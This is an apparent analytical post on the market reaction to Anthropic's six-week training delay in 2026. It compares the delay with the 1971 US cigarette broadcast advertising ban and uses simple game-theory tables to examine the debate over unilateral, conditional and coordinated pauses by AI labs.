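Comparing Anthropic with other AI companies leaves even less of its rise unexplained. When Reuters reported Anthropic up 11%, CoreWeave and Nebius, which both rent out computing for AI, were up almost 9% and almost 8% respectively. Anthropic was only two or three percentage points ahead of them, though the gap may have been wider by the close.

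The rise also doesn't show that the delay cost investors nothing. In the pricing example, pausing alone for six months lowered a company's value by up to 11.1%. At that rate, a six-week delay would take 2.6% off Anthropic's value, or about $42 billion. If investors subtracted that much, everything else that day must have raised the shares by about 19% instead of 16%. The shares have too little trading history for anyone to tell which figure is right.

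### Could the delay itself have raised the price?

Investors might have taken the delay as a sign of strength, reasoning that only a lab with a comfortable lead would give up six weeks. In the earlier example, a lab gained 13% when every investor became completely certain it was ahead, so 13% is the upper limit of this effect. A short delay is much less convincing, because a weaker lab could also delay for a few weeks. Anthropic had not started training the model, so it had nothing to show investors. This explanation would be more plausible if the price had jumped within minutes of the essay appearing and analysts had raised their forecasts for the next model. Rival labs should also have lost value, but Alphabet gained.

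Amodei describes a different benefit of restraint. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that other companies then became interested in copying it, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If investors believed the delay would help Anthropic hire and keep researchers, they could reasonably have paid more for the shares. They could check this against staff turnover and new contracts over the following months.

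The delay also didn't affect current products, which may explain why the shares didn't fall. It would explain a rise only if investors had feared something worse, such as a long halt or the withdrawal of a model already on sale. The prospectus had given them some reason to worry. In the earlier example, a lab's shares rose 3.7% when it ruled out a six-month pause that investors had thought 40% likely. Anthropic ruled out much less, since it said it might extend the delay, so relief is unlikely to have raised its shares by more than a few percent.

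Savings can't explain much of the gain either. If Anthropic let all of its short-term computing rentals lapse for six weeks, it would save about $2.3 billion at the third quarter's rate, less than 1% of the $260 billion its shareholders gained. Anthropic would also only postpone most of its training costs. Suppliers' share prices also suggest that investors didn't expect spending to fall. In September, when investors expected a slowdown to reduce spending, chip shares fell sharply. On November 30 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was up 3.6% in the afternoon, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic's chips, closed 3.8% higher, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026).

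A lower risk of an accident or of harsh regulation is harder to dismiss, but the risk would have to fall a lot to explain the gain. In the pricing example, the lab's profits had a 90% chance of surviving such events. Raising that chance to 100% would add 12.3% to the lab's value, which is less than Monday's gain. Even the 7% rise at the opening would require raising it to about 96%, which is a lot to expect from a six-week delay.

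The essay might have contributed more to the rise in Anthropic's shares than the delay did. Investors had worried about tougher AI rules since the midterm elections, and Amodei offered lawmakers a plan that Anthropic could accept. But the plan includes mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models, which not every shareholder would welcome. If investors had thought AI was becoming safer or its regulation more predictable, shares of other AI companies should have risen soon after the essay came out. Most of them did rise on Monday, but they had been recovering since the previous week.

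### Cryptography, revenue and scarce shares

Over the weekend, rumors spread that an AI lab, in most versions Anthropic, had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) thought the rumors were the largest of several reasons for Monday's rise. Reuters added to the excitement that day by reporting that Anthropic planned an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

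Other shares with no obvious connection to a training delay moved as one would expect if traders believed the rumors. Cybersecurity companies, which would get a lot of new business if a standard were broken, rose 8% to 10%. Companies tied to cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell on a day when most technology shares gained.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported the results about four and a half hours after Monday's close, too late to affect that day's price. The results were far milder than the rumors. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards but poses no practical risk to today's security.

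Anthropic's shares held their gains on Tuesday morning, as Tangermann (2026) noted in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*. They should have dropped that day if investors had bought only because they thought RSA-2048 was broken. Investors may have been impressed that an unreleased model could do original research in cryptography. That would be a signal of strength, but it would have come from the papers, which Anthropic could have published without delaying anything.

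The encryption story also stayed in the news. On Thursday, when Anthropic's shares set their record, four of the five biggest gainers among 385 stocks were cybersecurity companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks dominate December 3 session gainers, led by Zscaler's 14.2% surge* (2026).

Good news about sales was also circulating. 金融界 connected the morning's rise with an X post by Jukan, who shares technology industry rumors and had heard that Anthropic's November revenue was better than expected. The semiconductor analyst Jeff Pu forecast that annualized revenue would rise about 10% in November from $81 billion. Pu's forecast implied fourth-quarter revenue of $21.8 billion, which analysts already expected, so it should have moved the price less than a surprise would. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will show whether the rumor was right.

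The small number of shares available may have magnified all of these effects. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in total, according to Dina. If this includes the $26 billion of non-voting shares sold to business partners, the public bought about 1.13 billion shares at $83. 金融界's figures for price and market value imply that about 13.2 billion shares existed, so only around 8.5% of them had gone to the public. Most of the rest belonged to insiders and early investors, who usually may not sell for a period after a listing, known as a lock-up.

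So few shares are for sale that modest buying or selling can move the price a long way. This would help explain why Anthropic's shares fell so far in their first week and recovered so quickly, but not why people wanted to buy them on Monday. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, expects insider sales and the end of the lock-ups to help decide whether the price holds. If it falls sharply when more shares reach the market, without bad news, scarcity was probably an important part of the rise.

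A recovery in AI shares, the encryption rumors and talk of strong revenue most likely lifted a stock with few sellers. The delay probably had little effect on the price. Fortune's headline linked the jump to the delay, but the timing fits everything investors had read over the weekend just as well.

### OpenAI's essay that afternoon

Altman and Brockman published their own essay the same Monday, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence and shared safety standards for labs. If investors had concluded that OpenAI would slow down too, they would have seen Anthropic's delay as less of a unilateral pause. The pricing example implies that Anthropic's shares should then have lost less or recovered.

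The OpenAI essay came too late to explain the morning's rise in Anthropic's shares, which had been up nearly 9% since 9:47 a.m. Lotz writes that the essay came out later on Monday than Amodei's, and Axios had added it to the story by 3:12 p.m.

The cause of the last part of the gain is less clear. The shares rose 4.4%, from $102 in Reuters' afternoon report to $106.45 at the close, while the S&P 500 slipped slightly. Investors could have been responding to OpenAI's essay, but news of Anthropic's encryption announcement also came out that day, and Reuters' prices may have been minutes old when posted. For the essay to explain the rise, investors would also have had to believe that its proposals for the industry meant an actual slowdown at OpenAI. Comparing minute-by-minute trading records with the exact time the essay appeared would settle most of this.

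### Was the delay large enough to count?

AP reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He doesn't call it a pause, and in his essay he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay would barely slow dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group's model estimates the effect of the pretraining delay at a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. When pretraining begins in January, Anthropic will presumably have better methods than it had in November, and will recover much of the lost time.

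Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to it as AI did more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from every lab would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland considers even that too little and would rather stop AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement.

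Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the small steps. Amodei argues that Anthropic has more influence over other companies' safety practices when it is in the lead, but concedes that it also has some influence from behind. Mowshowitz takes this concession as a reason not to race for first place. Shareholders have a different interest, because a lab that gives up its lead also gives up part of its expected profits, however much good it does from second place.

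If Lifland is right about the size of the delay, the reaction to it says very little about the price of restraint. The table applies the pricing example to setbacks of different lengths, assuming that the lab acts alone and saves no money:

| How far the lab falls behind | Loss of value | Loss on a $91.88 share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay) | 0.2% | $0.17 |
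| 14 days (Lifland's lower estimate for the waiting period) | 0.9% | $0.78 |
| 6 weeks (the announced delay) | 2.6% | $2.35 |
| 6 months | 11.1% | $10.21 |
| 12 months | about 19% | about $18 |

Lifland's figures measure when dangerous capabilities arrive, but customers might still wait close to six more weeks for the next Claude model. The commercial cost is therefore probably between the first and third rows. Anthropic's shares moved by more than that cost in the first minutes of trading on Monday.

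The last row uses the odds from Gan's race model, in which the example lab's share of future profits would fall from 35% to about 26% if it fell a year behind all its rivals. An $18 loss would have lowered Anthropic's shares from $91.88 to about $74, roughly the previous week's low and well below what buyers paid in the offering.

Even 19% could be too low for a year-long pause, because the row leaves out damage to existing sales. Customers can leave Anthropic at short notice, and a model that leads the market today would be outdated by the end of the pause. If the lab also lost a fifth of the value of its existing business, its total loss would be about 26%. Investors would also start to wonder whether safety was still the real reason for the pause, a question that a six-week delay hardly raises.

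The cash from the offering and the chance to sell idle computing capacity would reduce the delay's harm to Anthropic. Its rivals might also slow down, either because they believed they should or because a government made them.

If Anthropic extends the delay in January, the market's reaction may be a better test. By the middle of the month, its shares will have traded for nearly 40 sessions. An extension without encryption rumors would also give investors much clearer evidence that the company was prepared to fall behind.

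## The 1971 US ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio

No AI pause has yet covered every leading lab, so nobody has seen how investors would price one. But the American cigarette industry has been through a restraint that applied to every company at once, a ban on television and radio advertising that took effect on January 2, 1971. Several of the companies were publicly traded, and economists now have decades of data on their sales, spending and share prices.

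The case for a ban resembled the case for a joint pause. Much cigarette advertising took customers from other brands without creating new smokers, so the companies' campaigns partly canceled each other out. A company that stopped advertising alone would lose customers, but if they all stopped together, each might keep its customers and save the money it had spent on advertising.

### Spending that cancels out

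Suppose two companies each earn $100 million before advertising costs, and each spends $30 million on advertising. If one stops while the other continues, customers worth $40 million move to the one that still advertises. The table shows one company's profit in millions of dollars:

| | Its rival advertises | Its rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company advertises | 70 | 110 |
| The company stops | 60 | 100 |

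Advertising pays whatever the rival does, so both companies advertise and earn 70. A ban on both would raise each company's profit to 100.

The example assumes that advertising brings no new customers to the market. Let c be what a ban saves each company, and m what each company loses because fewer people buy cigarettes at all. The ban changes each company's profit by c − m. In the example, c is 30 and m is 0. If m were 10, each company would gain only 20, and if m were above 30, the ban would reduce both companies' profits.

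For cigarettes, m was probably small. *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron, 1979) reports that a Philip Morris executive said in 1971 that the main purpose of television advertising was to get smokers to switch brands. The company had a reason to say so, since critics accused the industry of recruiting young people. But *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (Gallet, 1999) also found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban, though it did increase competition between the companies before the ban.

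A 1972 study by the economist James Hamilton estimated that advertising raised smoking by 95 cigarettes per person a year, according to *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 1989 report. That is about 2% of what the average adult smoked in 1970.

### How the companies came to offer a ban

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertising also had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in *Banzhaf v. FCC*. From 1968 to 1970, stations had to run one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette advertisements, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*. Doron puts the value of this airtime at $50 million a year.

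The rule gave the companies another reason to stop together. Each company's advertising helped keep the anti-smoking messages on the air, and those messages hurt every company's sales. But a company that stopped advertising alone would still have faced the messages prompted by its rivals' ads.

In 1969 the FCC proposed a rule banning cigarette commercials. That July, Philip Morris chairman Joseph Cullman told a Senate subcommittee that the nine American manufacturers were ready to stop advertising on television and radio. According to Time's *Tobacco*, they would stop at the end of the year if broadcasters agreed, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts expired. They also asked for protection from antitrust law, because broadcasters might sue them for collusion.

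Broadcasters earned about $225 million a year from cigarette advertising. They wanted to phase it out over three years and opposed the antitrust exemption. Congress then passed a ban, which President Nixon signed on April 1, 1970. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* notes that the ban's start moved from December 1 to January 2, 1971, to accommodate certain televised events. Six owners of radio stations challenged the law in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971) and lost.

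Despite their offer, the manufacturers might not have wanted a ban without government pressure. They were already losing sales to the anti-smoking messages, and the FCC might have imposed a ban anyway. But they also had reason to think a ban would increase their profits. According to Doron, the brokerage Smith, Barney estimated in 1968 that a ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by roughly 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies.

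### Where the advertising money went

The manufacturers reported their spending and sales to the government. Advertising is in millions of dollars and sales are in billions of cigarettes:

| Year | Television and radio | Newspapers and magazines | Other advertising | Total advertising | Cigarettes sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 217.4 | 64.2 | 33.1 | 314.7 | 534.2 |
| 1971 | 2.2 | 157.6 | 91.8 | 251.6 | 547.2 |
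| 1972 | 0 | 159.2 | 98.4 | 257.6 | 561.7 |
| 1973 | 0 | 157.7 | 89.8 | 247.5 | 584.7 |
| 1974 | 0 | 195.1 | 111.7 | 306.8 | 594.5 |

In 1971 the companies spent $215 million less on television and radio but $152 million more on other advertising. They saved $63 million, or 29 cents of every dollar they cut from broadcasting. Doron puts the industry's profit at about 1.5 cents a pack, which makes the saving roughly 15% of profits. If the companies had kept all the broadcast money, the saving would have been about half of profits, well within Smith, Barney's range.

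From 1971 to 1974, the companies spent about $195 million less on advertising than they would have at the 1970 rate. Most of the annual saving was gone by 1974, when advertising was only 2.5% below its 1970 level. A broader measure that includes promotions rose from $361 million in 1970 to $491 million in 1975. The manufacturers' figures from 1974 onward are inconsistent with Doron's claim that spending stayed well below its earlier average for five years after 1971.

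*The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011) models the companies' advertising decisions to explain this recovery, using internal industry data made public through lawsuits. The published version attributes 74% of the increase after the ban to the way competition in the industry develops over time, and the other 26% to learning, presumably about how to sell cigarettes without television.

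The ban may also have protected the existing companies from new competitors. Doron argues that a newcomer could hardly enter the market without national advertising. However, six companies already held more than 99% of the market, so there might have been few new entrants even without the ban.

After the ban, the existing companies kept competing by introducing new varieties. Cigarettes with 15 milligrams of tar or less grew from 3.6% of sales in 1970 to 22.7% in 1977, when they received about half of the industry's spending on advertising and promotion.

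*Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to stick with their usual brand after the ban, which would have helped companies keep their market shares. But it also found that demand became more sensitive to price, which gave companies more reason to undercut each other.

### Profits and share prices

Studies disagree about whether shareholders gained. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) compared several measures of competition before and after the ban and found that competition had weakened. *The Effect of Marketing Regulations on Efficiency* (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009) reports that Eckard also found a significant increase in industry profits, and that Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) reached a similar conclusion in an event study of the companies' shares.

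Iwasaki and Tremblay cite two later event studies, Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin's *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results on the Effect of the Cigarette Advertising Ban* (1999), as evidence that the ban did not raise tobacco companies' share returns.

Event studies can easily disagree about a law like this one because nearly two years passed between the FCC's proposal and the start of the ban, and investors could change their estimate of its probability at every hearing and vote. Researchers miss part of the effect if they leave out an important date, and they add random price movements if they include many unimportant ones. Investors also learned from the companies' offer in July 1969 that a ban was likely, so less of its effect was left for later dates.

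*Settling the Smoke* (Wooster and Gallet, 2005) uses daily returns for five listed manufacturers on 23 dates between 1964 and 1971 to estimate that antismoking policies cost the industry about $1.5 billion in total. The ban itself could still have helped the companies, because this figure covers the whole campaign against smoking.

Investors may have welcomed earlier limits on cigarette advertising. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* examined share returns around six episodes between 1950 and 1965. Returns fell during health scares and recovered when companies stopped using health fears to sell their own brands, and when the Federal Trade Commission arranged for them to drop claims about tar and nicotine. But those limits also reduced reminders that smoking was dangerous, which could have raised share prices even if the companies saved no money on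 advertising.

The same problem affects the studies of the 1971 ban, because removing cigarette advertising also ended the stations' obligation to broadcast anti-smoking messages. Hamilton estimated that these messages had cut smoking by 531 cigarettes per person a year, more than five times what advertising added. By his estimates, ending both would have raised smoking by 436 cigarettes, or about 11%. Sales per adult rose by less than 4% between 1970 and 1973, but even that increase would have helped profits. Some of any gain in profits may therefore have come from the end of the messages rather than the end of wasteful competition.

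Iwasaki and Tremblay studied the cigarette industry's costs rather than share prices. Using annual data from 1963 to 2002, they estimated the cheapest mix of production and marketing that could have achieved each year's sales. By this standard, the industry spent far too much on broadcast advertising before the ban. After the ban, the measured waste from choosing the wrong mix fell by about 89%, and total avoidable cost fell by about 48%.

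These results support the idea that cigarette companies' broadcast ads mostly canceled each other out. However, the method compares each year with the other years in the data, and 32 of the 40 years came after the ban. If something other than the ban made cigarettes cheaper to sell after 1970, broadcast advertising would look more wasteful than it was.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Training a frontier model both creates a better product and takes customers from rivals, so m is much larger for AI labs than it was for cigarette companies. In the earlier pricing example, a joint pause costs a lab about twice as much in delayed profits as it saves.

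Some training spending probably cancels out. Several labs spend heavily on developing similar models, and a small lead can win customers from a rival without making AI much more useful to those customers. But nobody has measured what share of the spending cancels out, and it would have to be large for a joint pause to raise profits.

A delay also loses a company more sales in a fast-growing market. American cigarette sales grew by about 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban, while Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in a single quarter of 2026. The ban also permanently ended cigarette companies' spending on television advertising, whereas a six-month pause would mostly postpone a lab's training costs.

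The cigarette companies could also leave television cheaply, because they offered to stop when their contracts expired. AI labs, by contrast, have committed to pay for computing many years ahead. A pause could save more money if it began when large contracts were due for renewal, but the labs' contracts end at different times.

The ban also kept foreign cigarette makers off American television. A national pause would not stop foreign AI labs from training, so the government would also have to restrict sales of foreign models to protect American labs in the same way.

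An advertising ban is hardest on newcomers, which need publicity more than established brands do, whereas a pause at the frontier hurts the leaders most, because weaker labs not covered by the pause can catch up.

Just as cigarette advertising moved from television to print, labs could move their computing power to reinforcement learning if a pause covered only pretraining. They would save little money, and AI might become only slightly safer. Saffer and Chaloupka estimated in *Tobacco Advertising* that a comprehensive set of advertising bans can reduce tobacco use by 6.3%, but they expected little change from the later American ban on outdoor advertising. A pause that left labs other ways to race could also have little effect.

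The cigarette ban is a better guide to what happens to suppliers. Broadcasters lost more than $200 million a year in cigarette advertising, and radio station owners went to court to stop the ban. Investors sold shares in chipmakers, which supply AI labs, when lab leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. But cigarette companies spent $93 million more on newspaper and magazine advertising in 1971 than in 1970. A partial AI pause could also benefit some suppliers if labs moved their spending to activities the rule still allowed.

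The cigarette case still supports the argument that companies can accept a restraint together that each would refuse alone. Nine competing manufacturers publicly offered to give up their main form of advertising if all of them did. AI labs have a similar reason to prefer a joint pause to a unilateral one, as long as the rule covers every serious competitor.

The cigarette ban gives much weaker support to the claim that a joint pause would raise the labs' profits. Cigarette companies sold to a mature market and their advertising created few new smokers, yet they soon spent most of the savings from the ban on competing in other ways. AI labs would also have to give up some of the growth that their investors are paying for.

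## Proposals for a pause that depends on what rivals do

The cigarette manufacturers avoided a fight over who should stop first by offering to stop together, but the leading AI labs have made no joint offer. In autumn 2026, people who agreed that AI was dangerous argued over whether one lab should stop even if the others did not.

They disagreed partly about ethics and partly about what rivals would do next. The second disagreement matters more to investors, because a pause costs a lab much less if other labs pause too.

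### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues against a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that a company worried about AI risk must stop regardless of what its rivals do, that its worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries keep racing.

Alexander most wants a global pause, preferably lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead allows. If they were two months ahead of the nearest careless competitor, they would spend those two months using AI on the brink of superintelligence for alignment research, then release the result just before the competitor caught up.

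Alexander calls this fallback dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped. The fallback requires careful companies to be in the lead at the critical moment. A careful company that stops today falls behind, and Alexander thinks activists are sacrificing the fallback for a tiny increase, or none, in the chance of a global pause.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes a similar argument about money. Monitoring models and delaying risky training are expensive, so a lab needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused now, Decker expects trailing companies to catch up and everyone to take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.)

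### Irving's case for stopping first

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a lab announces that it has stopped all its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller experiments on new capabilities. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If others don't pause in response, the lab resumes training.

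The lab would define the pause itself, in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It would then work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition and adapt it to their own work.

Irving argues that a promise to pause only if others do is no easier to get from a company than a promise to stop first. Managers at least know how to stop first, but a conditional promise would require the company to decide whether its rivals had really paused, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about their strategy. Companies, he argues, don't tend to act on evidence like that.

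Moving people to products should also soften the cost to shareholders by supporting sales of the lab's existing models.

### Mowshowitz, Buterin and the argument about good companies

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and that much of the hope lies in what happens if it does. He doubts that calls to stop do much harm to the prospects in that case. He thinks extreme calls might, but he expects reasonable ones to help on balance, though he isn't sure. His default is that people building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to.

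Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026). The careful companies, he writes, would have to race today to widen their lead and would pause only at the critical point. In practice, he says, people who openly want their own side to win have the same plan. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. A company's plan to get ahead because it is trustworthy fails that test, since every competitor can believe the same about itself.

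Alexander replied that he had never stopped asking for a bargain. In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he repeats that his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is one among the most careful companies. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but he compares a lab that stops alone to a country that gives up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, or to Ukraine surrendering.

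Pace thinks these comparisons leave out the danger that the better side creates. He offers another, in which a militia arms itself to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. A government that had defeated the cartels would still have to arrest the militia.

The comparisons differ on whether a careful lab's own research adds to the danger or mainly protects against someone else's. Investors can price a pause without settling that question, but they need to know whether rivals would follow.

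### When racing always pays

The earlier pricing example can show how much depends on the rivals' incentives. Suppose there are two labs, each worth $900 billion while both race. As before, a lab's value falls to $820 billion if it pauses alone for six months, and to $879 billion in a joint pause. This version also assumes that the $100 billion in future profits a lab loses by pausing alone goes to its rival.

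Now add the value of a lower risk of disaster or harsh regulation. Suppose a joint pause is worth 50 to each lab, which in the example means raising the chance that its profits survive from 90% to about 95%. Suppose one lab's pause is worth 10 to each. This table gives one lab's value in billions of dollars:

| | Its rival races | Its rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The lab races | 900 | 1,010 |
| The lab pauses | 830 | 929 |

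Each lab does better by racing, whether its rival races (900 against 830) or pauses (1,010 against 929). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs race and end up with 900, though both would prefer the 929 they would get if both paused.

A lab that promises to pause whatever its rival does achieves only a small gain in safety here, and its rival takes the 1,010. Merely saying that it will pause if its rival does is not much better, because the rival knows that the lab would earn more by breaking its word.

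The outcome changes if a contract or a law binds the lab to pause when its rival pauses and to race when its rival races. The rival can then no longer get 1,010 by racing while the lab pauses. It gets 929 if it pauses and 900 if it races, so it pauses. This works only if the lab can see what its rival is doing.

### When each lab prefers to pause if the other does

Suppose that carrying on while a rival pauses costs a lab 100. The government might give its contracts only to labs that had paused, for example, or researchers might quit. Only one number in the table changes:

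| | Its rival races | Its rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| The lab races | 900 | 910 |
| The lab pauses | 830 | 929 |

A lab still prefers to race if its rival races, but it now prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Both labs racing and both labs pausing are stable outcomes, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If they choose at the same moment, a lab would need to be about 79% sure that its rival will pause before pausing itself, since it gains 19 if the rival pauses and loses 70 if the rival races.

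| One lab's promise | If racing always pays | If each prefers to pause with the other |
|---|---|---|
| It will pause whatever happens | its rival races | its rival pauses |
| It will pause if its rival does, but nothing binds it | its rival doubts the promise and races | both can pause if they trust each other |
| It must pause if its rival does, and race otherwise | its rival pauses | its rival pauses |

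Much of the dispute over unilateral pauses depends on which column is closer to reality. Alexander's worry fits the middle column, where stopping first gives the lead to a less careful lab. Irving's plan is most likely to work in the right-hand column, where a lab that visibly stops gives its rival the assurance it was waiting for. None of the participants uses these numbers, so this is an inference about what their arguments assume.

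Greater fear of disaster alone can't move the example from one column to the other. Without the penalty of 100, a joint pause would have to be worth 121 more in safety than one lab's pause, but removing the whole 10% risk to profits would be worth only about 107. A lab's leaders might still prefer to pause together, because they may care about harm to people that doesn't reduce the company's profits. Shareholders who care only about returns would need some other reason, such as a law or a loss of customers.

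### What an exit clause does for investors

Irving's plan lets the lab resume if nobody follows. Suppose it waits one month. If losses are proportional to time, a month alone costs the lab about 12 instead of the 70 it would lose over six months, so its value falls to 888. Suppose also that investors see a 20% chance that the rival will join:

| Announcement | Value if the rival joins | Value if it doesn't | Value on the day |
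|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause whatever happens | 929 | 830 | 850 (−5.6%) |
| Pause that ends after a month unless the rival joins | 929 | 888 | 896 (−0.4%) |

With the exit clause, investors would raise their valuation of the lab if they thought the rival had more than a 29% chance of joining the pause. Without the clause, that threshold would be about 71%.

A shorter wait also reduces what the rival can gain by holding out. In the case where racing always pays, a rival that carries on gains about 18 for every month the other lab stays paused. If the wait is one month, the rival ends up with 918 by carrying on and 929 by joining. Joining remains the better choice until the wait reaches about seven weeks. This calculation assumes the rival believes the pause will continue once it joins.

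But rivals also respond to pressure from customers, employees and governments, which takes time to build. A company that expects its competitor to resume work in four weeks can issue a sympathetic statement and wait. No source in the dispute prices this effect, so its size is a guess. If the exit clause cut the chance that the rival joins from 20% to 5%, the lab would be worth 890 on the day of the announcement. Its shareholders would still be better off than at 850, even though the clause had made the pause much less likely to achieve anything.

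Shareholders who care only about the share price would therefore favor an exit clause even when it defeats the purpose of the pause. If the share price fell only slightly after a company announced a pause with an exit clause, that would be poor evidence that investors supported the pause, because they might expect it to end.

A cheap pause is also a weaker signal. A lab with a disappointing model could announce a conditional pause, move its engineers to products for a month, and blame its rivals when it resumed. By Spence's test, a cost of 12 would do little to discourage this bluff.

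### The 2023 scheme for pausing together

The idea of a pause that spreads from one lab to the others is older than this dispute. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause related work too.
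4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any lab's model failed the tests. Governments could also require the tests and the pauses by law. Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme was promising but warned that it might violate antitrust law.

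Their trigger is a failed test, whereas Irving's plan has no trigger beyond one lab's decision to stop. With a trigger set in advance, investors would know when to expect a pause, but the trigger works only if the tests are good enough to catch the danger. Carlsmith (2026) treats the ability to evaluate risk as a separate requirement for safe development, alongside safety progress and restraint, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, but the views in the paper are his own.

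The industry has adopted parts of the scheme. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.AI), promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, and a failure at one didn't oblige the others to stop.

Alaga and Schuett wanted one lab's caution to make others more cautious, but some later policies went in the opposite direction. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026. Under rules like these, one lab's carelessness can lead others to relax their own safeguards.

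The closest real case to these proposals came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, but no public evidence shows that either lab warned the other or made its pause depend on the other's. A rival that had promised to match either pause would have learned of it weeks late if it relied on public statements.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

A joint pause keeps relative positions fixed only among the labs that join. Alexander's fallback plan leaves some competitors out by design and lets them catch up before the leaders release anything.

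The race model from earlier gives a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose two leaders each expect 35% of future profits and the labs outside their agreement expect 30%. The leaders pause for six months, which wipes out their six-month lead over those labs. If Gan's odds for a head start again apply to only half of the profits, each leader's share falls to about 32.4%. Each leader's value falls by 7.8%, to about 830, before counting any gain in safety. That is close to the 8.9% a lab loses by pausing alone, even though neither leader has lost ground to the other.

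Meta has the most obvious reason to stay out, because a pause that froze positions would keep it behind, and its advertising business can pay for catching up. None of the endorsements of the September essay came from Meta. To join willingly, it might want an exemption until it caught up with the leaders, but that would take away some of the advantage they hoped to protect.

xAI is harder to predict, even though Musk endorsed the September call. If a joint pause led Anthropic and Google to rent less computing from its owner, SpaceX, that company would lose as a supplier while gaining time as a developer. It might also want to use any idle chips for its own models, so an agreement would have to cover the computing that labs rent to each other.

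A pause that left out Chinese labs would give them the same chance to catch up. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If so, the two governments are in something like the situation where each prefers to pause if the other does, and they mainly need to reassure each other. But the argument is about states, and a lab's shareholders would benefit only if both governments then made their own companies comply.

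Labs left out of a coalition may not respect a pause designed to keep them behind. Buterin thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from building large coalitions to building small ones, and he sympathizes with labs in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights. A small coalition can agree on a pause more easily, but the pause gives outsiders a commercial opportunity and little reason to pass it up. Published weights add another difficulty, because users can keep improving a model after its developer has paused.

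### Verification and what has to stop

A conditional pause works only if each lab can find out quickly that a rival has restarted. In the example where a lab always gains by racing, one that restarted secretly would gain about 18 for each month its rival failed to notice. After about seven weeks, that gain would exceed the 29 that each lab gets when both pause instead of racing. It took three weeks for the news to report that OpenAI had restarted training, and OpenAI wasn't trying to hide a breach of an agreement.

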